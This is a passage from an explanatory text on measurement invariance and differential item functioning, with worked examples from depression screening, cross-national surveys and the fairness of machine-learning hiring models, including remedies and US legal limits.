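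An item shows DIF only if groups respond to it differently at the same level of θ, the trait being measured. For example, teachers may report "can't stay seated" more often than parents do at the same level of disruptiveness, because lessons require children to sit. A researcher comparing a child's behaviour at home and at school needs to know this, even if the item should stay in the questionnaire.

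### Does the argument extend to demographic groups?

De Los Reyes and colleagues approve of invariance tests for performance measures, such as those used in admissions and hiring, because they see no compelling theory or evidence that demographic characteristics are relevant to the abilities those measures assess. They are less certain about youth mental health, where such characteristics help explain who becomes depressed, who gets care and who faces discrimination. They leave open whether making items equivalent across demographic groups could reduce validity there.

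These reasons do not count against testing for DIF. If discrimination makes one group more depressed, the difference is impact, which an invariance test allows. The argument applies only to differences in how equally depressed people show their depression, such as how often they cry.

Even then, the comparison with informants is imperfect. Researchers can observe the same child at home and at school, but they can't observe how a depressed man would behave if he were a woman. De Los Reyes and colleagues also note that disagreement between informants tends not to depend on the child's demographic characteristics. So evidence that informants' disagreements are meaningful does not show that DIF between demographic groups is meaningful too.

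### Can researchers compare countries without invariance?

Scalar invariance often fails when researchers compare many countries, so requiring it would rule out many comparisons. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021) argue in *Non-Invariance?* that the problem is overstated. They attribute much of the non-invariance to the arithmetic of scales with fixed endpoints, not to differences in how people understand the questions.

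Suppose people in two countries understand a yes-or-no question identically, and a one-unit rise in θ always adds 1 to the log-odds of "yes". That rise could take agreement from 50% to 73% in the first country but only from 95% to 98% in the second. A factor model that treats answers as continuous would then find a much smaller loading in the second country.

Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories can deal with this. They are right about the example, because a model of the log-odds would find the same slope in both countries. The arithmetic is a good reason to choose a suitable model, but not to stop testing. *Against the Mainstream* (2023), a reply to critics, restates the claim that failed tests are inconclusive, which is easier to defend because a failure can have several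 causes.

Welzel and colleagues also argue that non-invariance does little harm if countries' scores relate to other variables as theory predicts. Welzel and Inglehart (2015), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, had already proposed making such relationships the main criterion of validity. Using the example of emancipative values (roughly, support for personal freedom and equality), they argued that a construct's items can fail to correlate with one another among individuals even when the construct is strongly related to other variables at the country level.

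Meuleman and colleagues object that this check assumes the scores are comparable. They are right, because bias can create the expected correlations. Suppose countries' true values were unrelated to wealth, but people in richer countries agreed more readily with the questions. If this bias increased linearly with wealth and had half the standard deviation of the true values, countries' scores would correlate 0.45 with wealth. A simulation in a supplement to *The Index of Emancipative Values* illustrates how country-level bias can add to such correlations. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023) make the same point in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*.

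The two sides also disagree about what the items represent. A factor model assumes that the construct influences the answers and so makes them correlate. Welzel and colleagues treat the items as components that together make up the construct. *Benefits of a Pragmatic Approach* (Bratt, 2025) gives the example of measuring alcohol consumption by adding up drinks, which works even if people who drink more beer do not drink more wine. A factor model is unsuitable for such an index, but the components still have to be comparable. If a glass of wine is twice as large in one country, the same number of glasses does not mean the same consumption.

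Alexander Robitzsch and Oliver Lüdtke, two of the critics Bratt cites, go further and argue that comparing groups doesn't require invariance. They point out that a treatment can have a meaningful average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. They argue that the average difference between groups can likewise be meaningful even if the difference varies from item to item.

On the five-item depression scale discussed earlier, suppose the item with the gap of 0.4 is about crying, and men and women answer the other four alike. Assuming partial invariance then gives no difference in average θ, while weighting all five items equally puts women 0.1 units higher. Robitzsch and Lüdtke see no general statistical reason to prefer either approach. They are right that the choice can't be made from the data alone, because it depends on whether women's extra crying counts as extra depression.

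But after allowing for the loadings, the average difference in answers equals the difference in θ only if the items' biases cancel out. Robitzsch and Lüdtke replace the statistical requirement with a need for other evidence that the questions are equivalent, such as evidence of good translation.

### A test with 39 countries

Bratt examined how much the choice of method matters, using questions about social and political trust from 546,954 people in the European Social Survey. Scalar invariance failed across countries, but in every round of the survey, countries' simple average scores correlated at least 0.98 with scores from alignment. The two methods did not always agree about change over time, and for political trust in Belgium their correlation across rounds was only 0.79.

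Agreement between the methods does not prove that either is right. During the pandemic, nine of the 31 countries in the survey's tenth round let people fill in the questionnaire themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust in those countries was much lower than in the rounds before and after, probably because people give more socially acceptable answers to interviewers.

Alignment did not detect the problem. Among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, it classified 18% of the political trust parameters as non-invariant in the tenth round, compared with 27% in the ninth and 23% in the eleventh. A change that lowers all answers together looks like a real fall in trust.

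Bratt recommends simple averages for describing countries, but not for analysing individuals. This limits how far the cross-cultural dispute applies to trained models, which usually score individuals. Sočan, in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, shows that even scalar invariance is not enough for comparing individuals' total scores, because invariant scores need not be calibrated.

### What evidence can settle a case?

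To judge whether DIF is bias, analysts need evidence from outside the test. The table shows how they might investigate the crying item.

| Evidence | Possible study | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside criteria | Compare later relapse in men and women who gave the same answers to the other items | The outcome may be biased or have other causes |
| Expert review | Ask clinicians whether crying indicates depression equally well in both sexes | Experts may not recognise the cause of DIF |
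| Interviews | Ask men and women how they chose their answers | People may not know or admit their reasons |
| Experiments | Randomly assign people to "I had crying spells" or "I felt like crying" | The result shows what changes answers, not what belongs to the construct |

If the gap between the sexes shrank when the item asked about feeling like crying rather than about crying, men's reluctance to shed tears would be a likely explanation. It is probably not the whole explanation, because Han and colleagues found that Korean women also endorsed "feel like crying" more readily than men with comparable scores.

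Outside criteria are most useful when they are measured differently from the scores being tested, as observed behaviour was in the research on parents and teachers. A group difference in how scores predict an outcome does not by itself show that the scores are biased, because unbiased scores can also show predictive bias.

Analysts can also test an explanation on several items at once. *A multidimensionality-based DIF analysis paradigm* (Roussos and Stout, 1996) recommends forming hypotheses about the second attribute and testing bundles of items that share it, which gives more statistical power than testing each item alone. To investigate the tyre question, developers could write several questions about cars and several that test the same physics in other settings. If only the car questions favoured men, knowledge of cars would be a plausible cause.

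Researchers can't randomly assign people a sex or a first language, but they can study characteristics associated with these groups. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) proposes dividing group membership into components that are relevant or irrelevant to the construct and estimating the effect of the irrelevant component on answers. For the story problem, the irrelevant component might be English vocabulary. The estimate could give stronger grounds for revising an item than a DIF flag, but it requires causal assumptions, including that the analyst has accounted for other influences on both the component and the answers.

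Researchers can often change the suspected cause directly in a trained model's input, for example by having the model score the same answer in two dialects. Realistic text is hard to produce, however. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) points out that many collections start with standard English and convert it into African American English, so the dialect versions do not occur naturally. A difference in scores may then come from the awkward wording and not from the dialect. Researchers can reduce this risk by starting with text by speakers of the dialect and pairing it with a standard English version.

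## How large must a difference be, and what can be done about it?

Analysts who decide that a difference in functioning is bias still need to know whether it is large enough to matter. They can't judge this from statistical significance, because it also depends on sample size, as it does in the chi-square test for factor models.

### Effect sizes in score units

ETS handles this problem for exam questions by requiring a minimum size as well as a significant result before it puts an item in class C. For factor models, a common measure of size is dMACS, which Christopher Nye and Fritz Drasgow proposed in 2011:

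dMACS = (1 / SD) × √∫ [E₁(θ) − E₂(θ)]² f(θ) dθ

E₁(θ) and E₂(θ) are the two groups' expected answers at a given θ, f(θ) is the distribution of θ, and SD is the standard deviation of the answers. The formula squares the gap between the two expected answers at each θ, averages the squares over the population, takes the square root, and expresses the result in standard deviations.

Suppose θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the answers also have a standard deviation of 1. If women's expected answer is 0.4 higher than men's at every θ, dMACS is 0.4. If instead the loading is 0.5 for men and 0.8 for women, the gap in expected answers is 0.3θ, which averages zero, but dMACS is 0.3. Like the unsigned area between two item curves, dMACS doesn't show which group the item favours, so analysts should also report the average gap.

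The same formula works for a trained model's predictions. In the earlier example of a model that predicts CES-D totals from speech, the value is about 0.35 for the parallel pattern, in which women get three extra points at every label, and about 0.17 for the crossing pattern.

*A New Effect Size Statistic for Measurement Non-Invariance With Multiple Groups* extends dMACS to several groups and to combinations of characteristics, such as ethnicity and gender. It also describes a 2022 synthesis of 32 studies that tested the CES-D for invariance by gender. The studies' results differed drastically, and each of the 20 items failed the test in at least one study. Only a few studies reported enough information to calculate effect sizes, so readers can't easily tell whether the others found different amounts of bias or just had different sample sizes.

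### How a cut-off turns bias into errors

Suppose that true depression, measured in CES-D points, is normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 8 in both men and women. Observed scores also include a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 4. People are truly depressed if their true level is at least 16, and a clinic flags everyone whose observed score is at least 16. The questionnaire adds two extra points to every woman's score. The table shows the results for 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

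| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed and flagged | 181 | 203 |
| Depressed but missed | 46 | 24 |
| Not depressed but flagged | 70 | 124 |
| Not depressed and not flagged | 703 | 649 |

Two points are only about 0.22 standard deviations of the observed scores, which most researchers would call a small effect. Yet the clinic flags 80% of depressed men and 89% of depressed women (its sensitivity), so it misses depressed men at nearly twice the rate. Among people who are not depressed, it correctly clears 91% of men and 84% of women (its specificity), so its false alarm rate is almost 80% higher for women.

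The same bias has a larger relative effect at a more extreme cut-off. The clinic flags 77 men for every 100 women at a cut-off of 16, but would flag only 60 at a cut-off of 28.

Gonzalez and Pelham (2021), in *When Does Differential Item Functioning Matter for Screening?*, give a similar example. If Latino adults endorse items about crying more readily than equally depressed people from other groups, a cut-off score of 16 will flag some of them while missing people who are more depressed. Flagging the highest-scoring 10% instead would not solve the problem.

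### Is it worth dropping the item?

Ozcan and Lai (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Deleting (or Retaining) a Biased Item*, developed a way to estimate how dropping an item would change such decisions. Their R package, unbiasr, needs only the estimates from a factor model. It calculates three types of index:

- Overall accuracy combines the groups' results for measures such as sensitivity and specificity.
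- The adverse impact ratio starts with the share of the focal group that would pass the cut-off if its θ had the same distribution as the reference group's. It divides this by the share of the reference group that passes. Without measurement bias, the ratio is 1.
- Cohen's h compares two proportions, such as the groups' sensitivities after the same adjustment. It equals 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂, and researchers conventionally call 0.2 small.

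This adverse impact ratio differs from the one in US employment guidelines, which compares actual selection rates and therefore includes real differences between groups.

Ozcan and Lai illustrated the indices with published estimates for the CES-D, a depression scale, from 4,903 older people in China and 1,903 in the Netherlands. Six of the 20 items showed bias. With a cut-off of 16, the model classified 45.7% of the Chinese group and 14.4% of the Dutch group as at risk of depression. The adverse impact ratio was 0.908, so about 41.5% of the Dutch group would have been classified as at risk if they had been as depressed as the Chinese group. Most of the gap between the groups was therefore impact, meaning a real difference in depression, rather than item bias.

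Dropping the item "good", about feeling as good as other people, raised the ratio to 0.977. Dropping "failure" raised it only to 0.930, and dropping "depressed" or "fearful" made it worse. Without "good", h for the difference in sensitivity fell from 0.141 to 0.026. Overall accuracy barely changed, with sensitivity falling from 0.885 to 0.883.

Ozcan and Lai concluded that dropping "good" would reduce the effect of bias. They advised against also dropping "failure", which would have brought the ratio almost exactly to 1 but made the scale less accurate. The case for dropping "good" is modest, because the differences were already below the usual threshold for a small effect and the scale has only four items about positive feelings. The package also gives no confidence intervals. Ozcan and Lai borrowed the correlations between factors from another study and treated the four-category answers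 as continuous, so they intended the example only as an illustration.

### How many people does a test need?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. The table shows how many people a regression test needs in each group to have 80% power, at the 5% significance level, to detect a constant gap between groups. The gap is in standard deviations of the predictions around the regression line, and the sample sizes are for groups with similar labels.

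| Gap | People in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.3 | 175 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 |

A common rule of thumb for DIF tests is at least 200 people in each group. By this calculation, 200 per group is enough to reliably detect a gap of 0.28, but not one of 0.1.

No single minimum sample size suits every factor model, because power also depends on the number of items and how closely they follow θ. The simulations of alignment with 60 groups described earlier gave satisfactory results with 1,000 people per group. Analysts can simulate data with their expected group sizes and the smallest bias that would matter, then count how often their test detects that bias.

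Adding people to the larger group can't make up for a very small one. With 50 people in the focal group, the test would have 80% power only for gaps of about 0.4 or more, even if the reference group were unlimited. Differences specific to intersecting groups are even harder to detect. If the four groups defined by race and sex are the same size, detecting an extra disadvantage for black women takes four times as many people as detecting an equally large gap between all women and all men.

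Researchers with small samples often combine groups, which can hide differences among them. Schonfeld, Prytherch and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement invariance of the Pandemic Anxiety Inventory in different demographic groups*, compared 319 white people in the United Kingdom with 60 people of other ethnic origins. They had to merge two answer categories on one item because nobody in the smaller group had chosen one of them. They found invariance but advised caution about this comparison. With groups of these sizes, even the simple regression test would detect a gap of 0.2 only about 30% of the time.

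### Testing for equivalence

A non-significant result means only that the data are compatible with no difference. They may also be compatible with a serious one. To show that a model treats two groups similarly, an analyst needs an equivalence test:

1. Before seeing the results, the analyst chooses a margin, which is the largest difference that would be acceptable.
2. The analyst estimates the difference and its 90% confidence interval.
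3. If the whole interval lies within the margin, the analyst concludes that the groups are equivalent for practical purposes.

This amounts to two tests, each at the 5% level, of whether the difference is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper limit. The table shows the results for an estimated difference of 0.05 standard deviations and limits of −0.2 and 0.2.

| People in each group | 90% confidence interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent? |
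|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | −0.11 to 0.21 | No | Not shown |
| 1,000 | −0.02 to 0.12 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.08 | Yes | Yes |

With 200 people in each group, the analyst can conclude neither that the groups differ nor that they are equivalent. With 5,000 in each group, the analyst can conclude that they differ, but by too little to matter under the chosen standard.

The margin should reflect the consequences of bias. In the cut-off example, a bias of up to about 1.6 points would keep the flagging rate for men above 80% of the rate for women. A clinic that worries more about missing depressed men might choose a smaller margin. Analysts should first correct for error in the labels, because a false gap can offset a real one and make a biased model appear equivalent. If the bias may be nonuniform, they need to test the gap at several levels, particularly near the cut-off.

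### How often do questionnaires pass?

Hussey and Hughes (2020), in *Hidden Invalidity Among 15 Commonly Used Measures in Social and Personality Psychology*, examined 26 scales from 15 questionnaires, using data from nearly 82,000 people. They reported that only one scale (4%) had good validity. This was the Need for Cognition scale, which measures enjoyment of thinking. It was the only scale to show invariance across both age and gender, and the only one to pass all four types of check. Far more scales passed the other three checks: 88% for consistency between items, 100% for consistency over time and 73% for factor structure.

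But a scale could fail Hussey and Hughes's tests without working differently in different groups, because they first required a simple one-factor model to fit adequately in every group. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objected in a blog post, Replication Index's *hidden invalidity of personality measures* (2019), that a one-factor model does not allow for some people's tendency to agree with any statement. All five scales of the Big Five Inventory, a personality questionnaire, failed this first step for both age and gender, yet they passed 17 of the 20 later tests of equal loadings and intercepts.

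Schimmack's objection is persuasive, although changes in fit are hard to interpret when the starting model fits badly. Schimmack also analysed a different set of personality items from about 160,000 people, using a model that allowed for people's tendency to agree with statements. The loadings were similar for men and women, and only four items needed separate intercepts. This supports the view that men and women answer such items similarly, but Schimmack had adjusted the model to fit the data.

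*The Dire Disregard of Measurement Invariance Testing in Psychological Science* reports that psychologists had tested for invariance in only 4% of 929 comparisons in published articles. When the researchers ran 174 tests themselves, 26% reached scalar invariance and 58% failed completely. These figures do not show how large the violations were or whether they would change any decisions.

### Which remedies restore equal measurement?

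A remedy can give two groups the same average score without giving the same score to people with the same θ.

| Remedy | Does it restore equal measurement? | Does it equalise averages? |
|---|---|---|
| Revise or drop biased items | Yes, if the other items are fair | Only if the groups have the same average θ |
| Remove features | Only if those features caused the bias | It can narrow the gap |
| Rebalance the training data | Only if it offsets bias in the labels | It can narrow the gap |
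| Penalise group differences in training | Only if the penalty happens to be the right size | Yes, if the penalty is strong enough |
| Score groups separately | Yes, if each group's formula is correct | Yes, if the scores are standardised within each group |

Revising or dropping items corrects a questionnaire, but a model trained to predict the old scores needs retraining on new labels. Dropping items also makes a scale less reliable. If five items each have a loading of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 1, removing one lowers the reliability of the total score from 0.90 to 0.88.

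Removing features works best when they reveal group membership and carry little information about the construct. Rottman, Gardner and colleagues (2023), in *New Strategies for Addressing the Diversity–Validity Dilemma With Big Data*, give the example of the phrase "my husband". If managers rate men and women differently, a model can use the phrase as a proxy for sex when predicting those ratings, even if the phrase has nothing to do with job performance. But a feature can differ between groups because θ differs, and removing it then discards valid information. The remaining features may also reveal group membership.

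Rottman and colleagues repeatedly removed features that both increased group differences and made predictions less accurate. On recorded video interviews, this reduced group differences without making the scores worse at predicting the intended outcome. They worked for HireVue, which sells interview software, so they had a commercial interest in the result.

Rebalancing the training data seems to have only small effects. *Reducing subgroup differences in personnel selection through the application of machine learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment on 2,501 applicants to an American service company. The models predicted whether the company had screened each applicant in or out. In the original data, black applicants passed the screening at 77% of the rate for white applicants, and Hispanic applicants at 62%. The researchers added copies of successful black and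 Hispanic applicants, or artificial applicants resembling them, until the rates were equal.

In the most accurate model, this raised the ratio of black to white pass rates from 0.715 to 0.747, and the Hispanic-to-white ratio from 0.611 to 0.649. Accuracy fell from 70.6% to 69.3%. However, the researchers measured accuracy against the company's past decisions, and if those decisions were biased, a fairer model would look less accurate.

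### What a penalty does to the scores

Developers can also penalise group differences during training. In a simple version, the algorithm minimises

average squared error + k × (difference between the groups' average predictions)²

where a larger k puts more weight on equal averages. The finished model does not need to know anyone's group.

For selection decisions, Zhang and colleagues proved that the best compromise between expected job performance and equal selection rates ranks candidates by

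E(y | x) + λ × P(focal | x)

The first term is the expected performance of someone with features x, and the second adds points in proportion to the probability that the person belongs to the focal group. A model trained on labels with λ points added for the focal group would have the same formula. The penalty can therefore correct labels that are λ points too low for that group, but it adds bias if the labels are fair.

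Even with fair labels, a small adjustment may help. In the earlier example, two groups have average θ values of 0.5 and 0, and the test has a reliability of 0.5. The most accurate predictions use group averages, so people with the same θ get different predictions depending on their group. The table shows the effect of adding points to the lower group's predictions, assuming the features perfectly reveal which group each person belongs to.

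| Points added to the lower group | Average prediction (higher / lower group) | Expected prediction when θ is 1 (higher / lower group) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 / 0 | 0.75 / 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 / 0.25 | 0.75 / 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.75 / 1.00 |

Adding 0.25 to the lower-scoring group's predictions restores equal measurement but leaves a difference in averages. An addition of 0.50 equalises the averages but gives members of that group higher predictions than equally able members of the other group. A developer who sets the penalty by looking only at average scores or selection rates has no reason to stop once measurement is equal.

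In 4,320 simulation runs, Zhang and colleagues found significant predictive bias in about 90% of the penalised models. A common regression line typically overpredicted the job performance of minority candidates. These results do not show that the penalties caused measurement bias, because the middle row of the table also shows predictive bias.

The harms to employers and candidates are clearer. In one set of simulations, raising the required ratio of minority to majority selection rates from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered the correlation between predictions and job performance from 0.48 to 0.37. With a required ratio of at least 0.7, the penalised model rejected more than 20% of the minority candidates whom an unpenalised model would have selected. Minority candidates whose features resembled the majority's received a smaller adjustment, and they were often highly qualified.

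Other studies found smaller losses in predictive accuracy. Rottman and colleagues reported that a penalty worked better than removing features and preserved the scores' ability to predict the outcome. *Addressing the Diversity-Validity Dilemma in Personnel Selection* (Speer, Hickman and colleagues, 2025) tested the same method in simulations and six real assessment settings. The method often predicted performance about as well as ordinary methods, with less risk of adverse impact. This may be because, when many features overlap, several sets of weights predict almost equally well, and the penalty can favour a set with smaller group differences. But these studies judged the method by prediction and group differences, which do not show whether people with the same θ get the same score.

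### The legal limit on scoring groups separately

Scoring each group separately can be the most direct way to correct a constant gap or a difference in slope, but each group needs enough data of its own. Standardising scores within each group is cruder because it also removes real differences in average θ, as do the separate measurement models described earlier.

The Civil Rights Act of 1991 rules out such corrections in hiring and promotion in the United States. It bars employers from adjusting the scores of employment-related tests, using different cut-offs, or otherwise altering the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It makes no exception for adjustments that correct measurement bias. Zhang and colleagues consider it likely illegal to use a separate model for each group or to give a model demographic information about candidates when it scores them.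 Rottman and colleagues reach the same conclusion about transforming features differently for each group, which they regard as unequal treatment under the Civil Rights Act of 1964.

An employer can still use group membership to test for bias, and can then change the items, features or model for everyone. Penalties are harder to classify. They use group membership only during training, and the finished model applies one formula to every candidate, much as a test developer might drop a question after seeing how different groups answered it. But if the formula adds points for features that reveal race or sex, a court might treat it much like adjusting scores by group.

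The 1991 provision applies only to employment. A clinic that screens patients for depression could consider separate scoring, subject to other laws against discrimination.
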